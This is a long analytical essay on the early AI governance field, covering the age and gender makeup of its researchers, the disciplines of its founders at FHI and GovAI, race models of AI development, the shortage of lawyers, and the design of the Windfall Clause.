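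Luke Kemp, a prominent critic of the field, co-wrote the review and Open Philanthropy funded it, which should reassure readers on both sides. But the review overlaps only partly with AI governance. Around a quarter of the publications each year were about AI, and those include papers on the moral status of digital minds and on why fears about AI are exaggerated. The cluster labelled "Governance" is largely about catastrophes in general and solar geoengineering. The search would miss a report on chip export controls that never mentions existential risk, and anything published only on the Effective Altruism Forum.

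The review counts against the critics on one point. Jehn and colleagues found that a small group of authors wrote most of the work on food security and on the foundations of the field, but they did not find this in the other clusters, including AI. The literature on AI risk was spread across more authors than the size of the institutes would suggest.

### Why youth might matter

Youth affects the work more directly than the other three traits. A 27-year-old with a master's degree has worked for perhaps three or four years. It often takes longer than that to draft a major law, pass it and begin enforcing it, so a researcher of that age is unlikely to have seen the whole process from the inside. In the 2019 survey, half the respondents had been in effective altruism for three years or less.

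Short careers also make people depend on their seniors. Recent graduates have few publications for an employer to judge, so they need someone to vouch for them. In a field of perhaps a hundred people, the same few will act as referees, mentors and advisers to funders. On one of several measures, Rose found that when respondents credited the largest influences on their path, about 30% of the credit went to specific people they had dealt with, and some individuals mattered as much as whole organisations.

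Few people vouched for the respondents Open Philanthropy picked. It asked well-connected advisers to name people with valuable careers ahead of them. As a guide, the advisers were to consider whether they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop the person being magically shut out of the field. A handful of advisers then scored the expected value of each of the 217 respondents' careers. One adviser scored all of them, mostly without knowing them well, and the others corrected the scores where they disagreed.

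Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its scores were rough and that ranking people's careers felt "weird and risky". It used the scores to analyse the survey and kept them private, and there is no sign that anyone lost a job or a grant because of them. But it was the field's main funder and ran the survey to help decide what to fund, so a young researcher who wanted to argue that its priorities were wrong had reason to think about who might be asked for an opinion next time. It is unclear how often this changed what people wrote.

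Youth had advantages too. In 2016 nobody had long experience of governing advanced AI, and people without mortgages or established specialisms could take up a strange new subject quickly. That is a good reason to hire young people to ask new questions, but a weaker one for questions that other people had already worked on for decades, such as how inspectors verify an arms treaty.

The community should become somewhat older as its members age, provided they stay. In its report on the 2020 survey, Rethink Priorities suggested that older members might be dropping out faster, possibly because the movement was overwhelmingly young. The median age has risen since then, which is mildly encouraging, but it would also rise if fewer students were joining.

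## How large was the gender imbalance, and what explains it?

Roughly 70% of early AI governance researchers were probably men. That estimate relies mainly on a small survey of senior people in 2023, because nobody seems to have counted at the time. In surveys of neighbouring groups, the ratio ranges from two to nine men per woman, so any estimate based on them depends heavily on which group most resembles AI governance.

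### The counts

The EA Survey, which has the longest record, found in 2014 that 75.9% of its respondents were men and 22.5% were women. Men's share has stayed between 66% and 71% since 2018, and Rethink Priorities found almost no change between 2019 and 2020. Respondents counted as neither men nor women were non-binary or described their gender in their own words.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) came closest to surveying the field itself in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. The seven researchers, who all worked at GovAI, wrote to 92 people whom they considered leading experts on how companies building artificial general intelligence should behave. Of the 51 who replied, 32 were men, 14 were women and five preferred not to state their gender. Women were 30% of those who gave a gender, and between 27% and 37% of all respondents, depending on the gender of the other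 five.

The respondents who let GovAI print their names included Allan Dafoe, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jason Matheny, who first ran GovAI, CSER and CSET respectively, so the sample recognisably comes from the early community, but it covers only part of that community. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they were more likely to pick experts they already knew, and they suggest that future surveys include more junior people. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AI companies, none reported working in government, and some were technical researchers.

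The most lopsided figure comes from AE Studio, a company that researches AI alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that 84% of about 125 alignment researchers were male, and that men outnumbered women by about nine to one. The company surveyed effective altruists at the same time. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports about 375 respondents across the two samples, so about 250 were effective altruists, and that group had about two men per woman. The EA Survey, a separate effort, found a similar ratio, which lends the figure some support.

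*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that women make up 22% of the overall AI workforce and 15% of its senior executives. Researchers at other organisations produced these estimates, partly from public professional profiles.

| Population | Year | People | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | 2020 | 1,621 | 70.5% | 26.5% |
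| Effective altruists | 2022 | 3,245 | 66.2% | 29.3% |
| Effective altruists | 2024 | 1,916 | 68.8% | 26.3% |
| Leading experts on AGI safety and governance | 2023 | 51 | 62.7% | 27.5% |
| Technical alignment researchers | 2024 | about 125 | 84% | about 9% |
| AI workforce | published 2024 | not given | about 78% | 22% |

The figures for effective altruists include only those who answered the question about gender. The 9% for alignment researchers follows from the 84% and the nine-to-one ratio.

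How researchers recruit respondents can greatly change these figures. Berg and colleagues found nearly all of their alignment researchers through a post on LessWrong, a forum that has drawn far more men than women. Abdulsalam and colleagues surveyed AI professionals largely through groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI, and only 239 of their 796 complete responses came from men. They expected this skew and don't present their sample as representative of the field, but the nine-to-one ratio deserves some of the same suspicion. At about the same time, in winter 2023–24, the AI safety fellowship MATS had four men per woman among its scholars and twelve per woman among its mentors.

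AI governance was probably less male than alignment research. Among 719 applicants to MATS in 2024 and 2025 who stated their interests, governance leaned more towards women than any other subject, while mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, leaned furthest towards men. Women in the 2024 EA Survey also seemed slightly more likely than men to be planning careers in government and policy, although that difference could easily be chance. These applicants and respondents mostly came after the early period, but the preference is unlikely to have appeared only in 2023.

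If women were 27–30% of the 86 non-technical researchers estimated for 2022, there were about 23 to 26 of them. The alignment ratio would give eight or nine. I think the number is nearer 25, though staff lists may overstate women's share of researchers. In *EA Survey 2022*, men were significantly more likely than women to choose research as their career strategy and less likely to choose building organisations, which covers management and operations. Women could therefore make up 30% of an institute's listed staff but a noticeably smaller share of the people writing its papers.

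### Women who led, and the contrast with AI ethics

Women did lead some of the early work. Jade Leung helped found GovAI, and Helen Toner was CSET's first director of strategy. The experts Schuett and colleagues named included Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank), Jessica Newman of Berkeley's AI Security Initiative, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto. Joslyn Barnhart, whom GovAI had hosted in 2019 and 2020, was at Google DeepMind when she answered the survey. Still, the first heads of FHI, CSER, GovAI and CSET were all men.

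Several founding figures in AI ethics were women. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru wrote the 2018 study of commercial face-analysis systems, which much of the later work on bias cites. In 2019, Kate Crawford, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker documented the shortage of women and black employees at AI companies. There seems to be no count of AI ethics researchers by gender, so this comparison covers only the best-known people in each community. The difference may have been smaller among other researchers.

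The two communities also saw the imbalance differently. Abdulsalam and colleagues review research arguing that unrepresentative teams build worse systems, including models that link occupations to one gender. On that view, a mostly male laboratory is itself a safety problem. Someone who worries mainly about extinction is more likely to treat the imbalance as a personnel matter. Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate 50 safety practices, none of which concerned staff diversity. When they invited additions, one respondent proposed programmes to improve it.

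### Small advantages at each step

Small advantages could compound for men, as they do for people with ties to effective altruism. The EA Survey's split is roughly 70 men to 30 women, or 2.33 men per woman. If men from such a pool passed each selection step at 1.2 times the women's rate, there would be 4.03 men per woman after three steps, making the remaining group 80% men. To reach the alignment survey's nine-to-one ratio in three steps, men would have to pass each step at 1.57 times the women's rate.

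The early governance fellowships don't seem to have published application figures by gender. The nearest substitute is MATS, which places about 120 fellows with mentors in each round and now includes policy and technical governance tracks. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives figures for four recent rounds, the last in summer 2026. The analysis is unsigned, so it deserves less trust than an official report, but its figures look plausible next to the ratio of 2.6 men per woman that MATS staff gave for summer 2024 applicants.

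| Round | Applicants who gave a gender | Women among them | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 517 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 845 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 700 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 1,373 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

An applicant passed by meeting the mentors' standard, although the analysis has to use a proxy for this in rounds 7 and 8. Women passed at a higher rate in two rounds and men in the other two, but the margins of error overlap in all four. In round 10, the plausible range was 6.7–10.2% for men and 4.9–9.8% for women. About 2,200 people applied to that round, so the table leaves out several hundred who never finished an application or didn't give a gender.

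Combining the rounds gives a slightly firmer estimate. In total, 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) and 77 of 989 women (7.8%) passed. Men therefore passed at about 1.05 times the women's rate, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 1.35. Men could still have an advantage of 1.2 in a single selection, but the best guess is much smaller. If the advantage were 1.05 at each of three steps, a pool that started at 70% men would end up 73% men.

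So at MATS most of the imbalance was already there when people applied. That may not have been true of the early governance programmes, which were smaller and relied more on interviews and personal knowledge of candidates. Even a slight bias in selection could have mattered. In one computer simulation of a company's promotions, a bias that explained 1% of the variation in evaluation scores reduced women's share from half of the entrants to 35% of the top level.

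### Before anyone applied

Some of the shortage of women comes from the subjects that recruits had studied. Software engineering and physics are each about 80% male and mathematics is about 60% male, while the humanities are about 60% female. FHI's preferred degrees for its research scholars leaned heavily towards mathematics, computing and the natural sciences.

Subject matter can't fully explain the imbalance, at least for alignment. If alignment researchers were a cross-section of people in AI, about 22% of them would be women, and Berg and colleagues found less than half that share. Among the GovAI experts, the share was 30%, which is higher than in AI. But a field that studies institutions and policy could also have recruited from law, history and politics, and 30% looks low compared with those fields.

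Outreach explains another part of the imbalance. A member of the survey team reported in the discussion of *EA Survey 2022* that among people who had heard of effective altruism, men outnumbered women by about three to two. The survey had about 2.3 male respondents for every woman that year. If the two figures are comparable, among people who had heard of the movement, men were about one and a half times as likely as women to take the survey. The comparison is crude because one figure comes from a survey of public awareness and the other from a self-selected international sample. Still, it suggests that something besides publicity put women off or drew men in.

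One reader in the same discussion thought that a gender imbalance can sustain itself. Many people prefer groups that include a fair number of others like them, so a group that starts out mostly male may stay that way without discrimination, even long after the original cause has gone. This would fit the EA Survey, in which men's share has barely changed since 2018, but it is hard to test because discrimination would also keep that share steady.

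### Culture and retention

Organisers of the movement's London group recorded attendance between 2016 and 2018, judging people's gender from their names and appearance. Women were as likely as men to come to one event but less likely to come back. They attended talks and reading groups about as often as men did, but went to socials and strategy meetings much less often. That difference matters because mentors and referees in the field often found people through their own networks, and few people make those connections at lectures.

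In the EA Survey, newer members include a higher proportion of women than longer-standing ones, which could mean that recruitment had improved or that women were leaving faster than men. Suppose 50 men and 50 women join every year, and each year ten women and five men from each intake drop out. After two years the oldest intake has 30 women and 40 men, while the newest is still evenly split, so recruitment seems to have improved even though it hasn't changed. To separate the two explanations, the survey team followed each intake from one survey to the next. *EA Survey 2022* reports no significant difference in dropout between men and women.

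The London figures and the survey may both be right. A woman who went to one meeting and disliked it would probably never have filled in the survey, so the team could measure losses only among people who had already joined. If both are right, much of the loss happened early, before women had applied for anything.

Those who stayed didn't report much unhappiness with the conferences. Women and non-binary people at EA Global rated it 4.46 out of 5 for being welcoming, compared with 4.56 from men, a gap small enough to be chance. In interviews between 2017 and 2022, a member of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team heard more specific complaints from women who knew four organisations with especially homogeneous staffs, including some who had turned down jobs there. Being mistaken for visitors or operations staff discouraged women researchers. Poor treatment of operations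 staff compounded the problem where most of those staff were women. Being one of very few women also made it riskier to speak up, because a mistake might reflect on all of them.

In February 2023, TIME magazine published an article about cultural problems in effective altruism, including sexual misconduct. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had worked at FHI, then identified himself as one of the people it described. EA Global had had a code of conduct and a contact person for complaints since 2015. The community health team responded with a larger study of how gender affected people's experiences, drawing on conference feedback, surveys and about 40 interviews with women and non-binary people. The team sent the results to organisations, office managers and group organisers in 2023 but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot judge how common the problems were.

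The surveys also don't show whether the reports drove women away. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of women answering the EA Survey fell by 47%, from 950 to 504, while the number of men fell by 39%. Women leaving at a higher rate than men would produce this pattern, but fewer people took the survey overall, and the movement had also been damaged by the collapse in late 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of its largest donors. People who joined in 2024 were also markedly more balanced by gender than those who joined earlier.

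There is even less evidence on harassment for the early governance institutes, and there seems to be no published count of complaints for any of them. Publicity in 2023 can't have affected who applied to GovAI in 2019, but the conduct reported then might have, if women heard about it privately and stayed away. A survey of members would miss those women.

### What organisations tried

The longest-running effort is Magnify Mentoring, which Kathryn Mecrow-Flynn and Catherine Low founded as WANBAM in 2019, after a discussion at an EA Global meetup for women and non-binary people. It pairs women, non-binary people and trans people with mentors who advise them on doing good with their careers, and in 2023 it ran a trial round for other under-represented groups. Mentoring is a sensible response to a field that relied on personal contacts. People inside the movement credit the programme with some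 of the improvement among newcomers, but admit they can't be sure what caused it. Magnify started late compared with Women in Machine Learning, which dates from 2006, and Athena, a mentoring programme for women in alignment research, began only in 2024.

Several employers also removed names from the first stage of applications, but reported that this did little to bring more under-represented candidates through. Research on anonymous applications elsewhere is similarly mixed, partly because some employers already favour women and minority candidates when they can identify them. Another possible reason, suggested by the MATS figures, is that men and women already pass at nearly the same rate, which would leave little for hiding names to correct. Anonymity is still useful in a field this small, because the person marking a test may well know the applicant.

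Other employers gave more weight to work tests, which are short paid or unpaid samples of the job, so that a famous university or a confident manner would count for less. There are no separate results for these tests. Some organisations asked staff to suggest promising women and wrote to them directly, or advertised beyond the movement's usual job boards. One kept its hiring rounds open until it had qualified candidates from under-represented groups, but stopped doing so because its programmes were struggling without staff. Employers in Britain and the United States generally can't use gender to decide between finalists, so they have to make most of their efforts earlier in the hiring process.

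Some of these organisations did end up with more diverse staff, though not always in senior roles. The four that had commissioned interviews with women mostly made no clear use of the interviews. Effective Altruism Sweden, a national group, had the best result. It changed how it described itself, ran workshops and offered focused career coaching, and the number of women rose significantly among its new members and attendees at its national conference. No governance institute seems to have published anything comparable.

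This fits the application figures reasonably well. There is a little evidence for the measures that changed who turned up, but almost none for those that changed how employers judged applicants. This difference in evidence may also reflect record-keeping, since a conference can count its attendees more easily than a ten-person institute can evaluate its hiring.

### Would more women have changed the research?

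Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences between men's and women's views on what AI companies should do, either on any single practice or on average. Women supported most of the 50 practices somewhat more than men did. For example, on a scale from −2 to 2, women's average support for companies increasing their computing power only gradually was 1.57, and men's was 1.13. The sample included 14 women, so the test could easily miss a real difference of that size. Nearly all respondents also agreed with nearly all the practices, which leaves little room for any two groups to differ.

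In the wider effective altruism movement, women and non-binary people gave climate change, mental health and global poverty a higher priority than men did. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* describes these effects as small compared with the effect of engagement. The most involved members gave AI risk a higher priority than others did. Recruiting more women through the same channels, and keeping those who became most involved, might therefore have changed the field's priorities little.

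Berg and colleagues found that, among alignment researchers, women were less inclined than men to favour controlling AI systems and more inclined to favour coexisting with them. If women were about 9% of the sample, though, this finding depends on the answers of only eleven or twelve women. The women and men also disagreed about whether alignment research requires an engineering background, and so about which disciplines the field should have been recruiting from.

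## Were the founders really philosophers and economists?

The claim that philosophers and economists founded AI governance fits FHI fairly well but GovAI badly. A philosopher founded FHI, and in its early job adverts it mostly sought economists, philosophers and people from technical subjects. GovAI developed inside FHI, but a political scientist ran it, and most of the early members whose field is known came from politics or law.

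### Whom FHI wanted

Sandberg names philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics as typical disciplines at FHI. The University of Oxford's directory of experts, *Keyword listing for 'Future'*, lists FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, as Professor of Applied Ethics. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, FHI's book on existential risk for general readers, is also a philosopher.

FHI's recruitment followed the same pattern. Conn (2015), in *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!*, published the adverts for four postdoctoral posts:

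- The technical safety post called for computer science, mathematics or statistics.
- The AI policy post suggested economics, political science, social science or risk analysis.
- The AI strategy post asked for a background in science, technology or philosophy, and gave computer science and economics as examples.
- The fourth post, on decisions under uncertainty, combined philosophy, mathematics and economics.

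Economics therefore appears in three adverts, philosophy in two and political science in one. Law appears in none, even though the policy researcher would be analysing policy options. The lists were only suggestions, so a lawyer could still have applied. FHI later drew on a wider range of subjects for its junior places. From 2018 it funded doctoral students at Oxford, and Sandberg says they included people in law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology.

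### Who was at GovAI

GovAI's annual reports for 2018 to 2020 name many researchers and affiliates but don't give their degrees. The best short list of founders is the caption to Sandberg's photograph of the programme's launch in 2017. The table classifies each of the nine people by their highest known degree, or by their academic post if no degree is known. It illustrates one team and doesn't cover the whole field.

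| Person | Field | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | Professor of Applied Ethics at Oxford |
| Allan Dafoe | Political science | Former professor at Yale, working on peace between great powers |
| Jade Leung | Political science | Oxford doctorate on who will govern AI |
| Baobao Zhang | Political science | Later academic post |
| Carrick Flynn | Law | Law degree from Yale |
| Ben Garfinkel, Roxanne Heston, Laura Pomarius, Tanya Singh | Unclear | None specific enough |

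Of the five people whose field is known, three came from political science, one from philosophy and none from economics. Philosophy and economics together could account for between one and five of the nine, depending on what the other four studied. At least one of those four, Singh, was an administrator.

The evidence is better for some people than for others. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, Dafoe's research at Yale covered the causes of peace between liberal states, and reputation and honour as motives for war. The Fundación Bankinter's short biography, *Jade Leung*, lists the geopolitics of AI as the subject of her doctorate. Her thesis traced how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography changed as each technology matured. Zhang's entry is the weakest because it relies on the position GovAI lists for her years later.

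Other early members make the charge look even weaker. Jeffrey Ding later took a post in political science, Cullen O'Keefe in law, and Ulrike Franke in foreign policy. Miles Brundage, who led the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, came from science policy. Of the five established academics GovAI took on or hosted in 2019, four worked on politics and one, Anton Korinek, on economics.

Economists took part mostly as guests. GovAI held five webinars in 2020, two of them directly about economics, with speakers including Daron Acemoğlu and Joseph Stiglitz.

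GovAI's research for 2019 also leans towards politics. It lists eleven major reports and academic publications, including Leung's thesis. Six are in political science or international relations, on subjects such as American public opinion, China's AI plans and whether the world needs a central organisation for AI. Two are mainly philosophical, two are closest to economics, and the last compares publishing AI research with disclosing flaws in software. One or two could be classified differently, but politics would still be the largest group. Some staff also continued to do ordinary political science. In 2020, Dafoe, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and a colleague at Georgetown published a paper on whether giving women the vote makes democracies more peaceful, using survey experiments and data on conflicts between countries.

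The charge does fit some people who worked outside GovAI. According to a set of biographies from the Future of Life Institute (2019), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, Amanda Askell had just finished a doctorate in philosophy at New York University and was already working on AI policy at OpenAI. Her thesis was on infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of value.

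The EA Survey also gives the charge some support, but only for the wider movement. Computer science and mathematics were the most common subjects of study among its respondents, with philosophy and economics close behind. Philosophy's high ranking is striking because it is a small subject at most universities. But the respondents include programmers who gave to charity and never worked on policy. If GovAI had recruited from them at random, it would have had more computer scientists than philosophers, and probably fewer political scientists than it did.

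### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) shows which disciplines the field's founders thought they needed. GovAI called it the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce researchers to the problems that might matter. The first of its three parts, on the technical landscape, covers what AI might become able to do, how quickly, and how safely. The second covers politics within and between countries. The third, on ideal governance, is about which values and institutions people would choose if they could cooperate.

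The first part of Dafoe's research agenda calls for computer scientists and forecasters, the second for political scientists, and much of the third for philosophers. Dafoe took questions from international relations about whether states would race to build advanced AI, whether the race could lead to war, and whether rivals could check that each was keeping an agreement. He took questions from economics about jobs, inequality and markets in which a few AI companies might capture most of the profits. A specialist in arms control would have recognised many of these problems, even without knowing any machine learning.

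The agenda has less on how governments make rules work at home. A researcher could learn from it why states might want to limit dangerous AI, but not much about how a regulator gets the power to inspect a company, or what a court would need before finding the company negligent. This is partly because it focuses on extreme risks and relations between great powers. The Future of Life Institute reported that the programme's directors described their mission as studying the political, economic, military, governance and ethical sides of the transition to advanced AI. Governance could include law, but law wasn't listed separately, and the field's shortage of lawyers affected its research.

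GovAI also aimed its teaching material at students of international politics. In 2018 Remco Zwetsloot wrote a syllabus on AI and international security for people new to both subjects, AI researchers curious about international relations, and international relations scholars who wanted to work on AI. A second syllabus, in 2020, covered AI in China.

Dafoe didn't think his own discipline was enough. In 2020 he argued that nobody knew what technical or geopolitical form the problem would take, so the field should acquire "a diverse portfolio of expertise". The same year, GovAI said its work covered only a small fraction of the problem.

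### Expected value

Philosophers made expected-value reasoning central to the field, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total. An early example is Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (dated to 2003 in the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*). Bostrom compared the loss from delaying technological progress with the loss of the entire future, and concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

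Suppose that civilisation could last a billion years and that every year is worth the same. A ten-year delay then loses one part in 100 million of the future's value, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. If the future is a thousand times shorter, the threshold is still only one in 100,000. Sandberg presents this as a strength of the method, because even large errors may leave the conclusion unchanged when one quantity is many orders of magnitude larger than another.

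That protects the argument against mistakes about how long the future is, but not against mistakes about what a policy does. A delay might let a less careful developer catch up, which would raise the risk, and the same enormous number would then be a reason against the delay. Estimating whether a policy raises or lowers the risk takes knowledge of companies, governments and incentives, which the calculation can't supply. Bostrom described a related problem in a 2009 paper on what he called Pascal's mugging, in which someone wins an argument merely by promising a reward so large that it outweighs the tiny chance of it ever being paid.

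### Models of races

The main tool the field took from economics was game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)'s list of its papers on AI governance begins with "Racing to the precipice", a 2013 model of competing AI developers by Stuart Armstrong, Carl Shulman and Bostrom. Armstrong had joined FHI as a technical safety researcher and Bostrom was a philosopher, so the method didn't require a degree in economics.

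In an example of such a model, two teams race to build AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that its AI turns out safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus *s*, and the team with the higher score wins. The leading team's ability exceeds its rival's by *L*. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe success by its rival at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing.

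If the leader chooses *s*, the team behind can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *L*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Undercutting is therefore the better choice whenever *s* is greater than *L*/*e*, so the leader can't go above that level without giving its rival a reason to overtake.

With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If both teams think losing is as bad as a disaster, *e* is 1 and the chance rises to 80%. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

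This helps separate the possible remedies. A policy could widen the leader's advantage, make safety less burdensome, or make losing less damaging. GovAI's windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to share extremely large profits, can be understood as an attempt at the last. In 2019, Askell, Brundage and Jack Clark took up the problem from inside a company, in an OpenAI blog post on why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety.

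Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's abilities. Many scholars of international relations would expect the opposite, since states that misjudge each other's strength are more likely to go to war. Both views can be right, because a trailing team in the model can use good information to work out exactly how much safety it must give up to win, while a weaker state in a crisis may use it to decide not to fight. Which one applies to AI depends on facts about the competitors that the model leaves out, such as whether they are companies or states and whether anyone can punish them for neglecting safety. The model also assumes that safety always slows development, which may not hold if customers or regulators reject unsafe products.

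Political scientists built formal models too. In a paper on attack and defence, Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. Their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks suggested that growing investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. Suppose software has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders miss. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers have about nine to use. At 50% they have about 25, but at 90% they are back to about nine, because defenders miss only about ten. Political scientists therefore also brought the kind of simplified mathematics that a critic might object to.

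### Abstraction from institutions

The early researchers often wrote about what policy should achieve without saying which institution should carry it out. For example, "Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI", which GovAI listed among its 2018 research, describes what would be unusual about a world with superintelligent AI, then works out which considerations should count for more there than in ordinary policy. Its three authors recommend a direction of change that people with different political starting points could all follow, which they call a vector field approach, and leave concrete policies to later work.

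Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, a philosopher, a political scientist and a lawyer, wrote one of the field's most abstract papers together. Their abstraction was reasonable, because nobody in 2018 knew which companies would lead or which governments would act, and detailed advice to one agency could have been useless within a few years. Abstract principles could also lead to more specific proposals. One of the paper's aims is that everyone should benefit from advanced AI, and Dafoe and Flynn later helped write the windfall clause, a proposed contract for bringing that about.

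Other work from the same team examined institutions in detail. Peter Cihon wrote a 2019 report on ISO and IEEE, two of the main bodies that set technical standards, and pointed out that leading AI research organisations were conspicuously absent from their work on AI. With Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, he also used the history of other international regimes to compare a central AI organisation with a looser arrangement.

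FHI's culture may explain the abstraction better than its members' degrees do. Sandberg says that FHI gave little weight to credentials or to staying within one's subject, and that it often found job applicants too narrowly focused. Bostrom recalled that Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, first volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. FHI hired people on short contracts and extended perhaps 30% of them, which favoured those who enjoyed its wide-ranging discussions. A political scientist or lawyer who thrived there probably already liked abstract argument, which would help explain why hiring managers complained about abstraction in a field where philosophers were a minority.

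## What did the shortage of lawyers leave out?

Carrick Flynn was the only GovAI founder known to have a law degree, and few lawyers joined him before 2022. Cullen O'Keefe, a Harvard Law graduate, was working at GovAI by 2019. In 2020 he helped Christoph Winter, Eric Martínez and Jonas Schuett (now Jonas Freund) found the Legal Priorities Project, a small institute for legal research.

Nobody seems to have counted the lawyers. The Legal Priorities Project had the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff in 2022, including contractors, and AI was only one of its subjects. Probably fewer than ten lawyers worked on advanced AI at the non-profit institutes, excluding CSET, where the number is unknown. The AI companies' policy teams may have had more.

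### The Legal Priorities Project

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project came from the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018, and the project also had roots in a Facebook group on effective altruism and law. *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project* (Schuett, 2020) presented it to the Effective Altruism Forum as a new effective altruist organisation with two rounds of funding from the donor Ben Delo. The project brought law, a missing discipline, into the field, but it did so through the same effective altruist network as everyone else.

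The founders originally complained more about legal scholarship than about AI governance. Global priorities research, the study of which problems most deserve attention, drew on philosophy and economics, and they wanted a legal counterpart. In their research agenda, Winter, Schuett and colleagues (2021) argued that legal scholars neglected the question of which problems to work on. They set out their philosophical foundations first, then suggested projects on AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and research about research. They named space governance and animal law as possible later additions. The agenda included a detailed plan for work on AI regulation, but only as one part of a much broader programme.

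The project could perhaps have grown faster. When it launched, many big American law firms had delayed their new recruits' start dates until January because of the pandemic, and a reader suggested approaching these graduates. The team replied that it was limiting its search for collaborators while it built a reputation for good work. That was a reasonable choice for a new institute, but it suggests that a lack of candidates wasn't the only reason for the shortage of lawyers.

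*Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that the institute explored subjects from pandemic preparedness to institutional design before concluding that AI was the most important legal challenge. The institute also saw a clear gap in rigorous legal research on AI. It dropped the other subjects and took its new name, which an effective altruism wiki entry, *Institute for Law and AI*, already used in August 2024.

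According to LawAI's annual report for 2025, its staff grew from 20 to 28 that year and it spent $5.1 million. It has one team for US law, one for EU law and one for new legal ideas, such as designing AI agents to refuse illegal instructions. Applications to its fellowships rose from 638 to 6,089 in a year, so it no longer has much trouble finding interested people.

### How the Windfall Clause works

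GovAI's Windfall Clause shows what lawyers could contribute to the early research and what a couple of them were likely to miss. Six researchers wrote it, including O'Keefe and Flynn. The full report, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract, well in advance, to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformation of the economy could produce them. The money would go to a fund, or perhaps to a trust with every living person as a beneficiary.

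The amount owed depends on a company's profits relative to gross world product, the total output of the world economy. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper of the same name, suggested brackets like those of an income tax:

| Slice of profits, as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

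Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

That is a very large gift, and directors have a legal duty to act in the company's best interests. O'Keefe and his co-authors answered that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of making such profits and would then pay $488 billion every year from 2060, and they discounted future payments at 10% a year. In 2010 dollars, the expected cost came to $649 million, compared with the $414 million given by Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015.

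That calculation mistakenly multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The standard method at a 10% rate is to divide by 1.1, which gives an expected cost of about $1.08 billion. The legal argument still holds, because this figure covers the whole commitment, whereas Gilead gave its money in a single year. But the clause is noticeably more expensive than first estimated.

Most of the paper's legal analysis concerns Delaware, whose law governs many American companies. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess directors unless they were enriching themselves or grossly negligent. The paper compares the clause to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made over $5.3 billion from them. That would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but the options were reasonable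 when Facebook granted them.

A shareholder might instead wait until the money was due and ask a court to stop the payment. O'Keefe and colleagues thought this would fail too, because courts are very reluctant to take contractual rights away from an innocent recipient, and because the time limit for a challenge, normally three years, would start when the contract was signed.

They also tried to close some loopholes. If a company moved its profits to a subsidiary, the contract could count the subsidiary's profits too. If it sold the AI system to a company that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit. They acknowledged that making the clause enforceable was complex and needed more thorough treatment, and that none of them was an expert in Chinese law, although China had many of the important AI companies.

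### What the critics found

One of the first critics was Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher and not a lawyer. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* (2020), he argued that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. That figure is too high for the brackets above, since a company with those profits would owe only about $1.7 trillion in the 2060 example. But no charity could match even a small fraction of a legal budget of that size.

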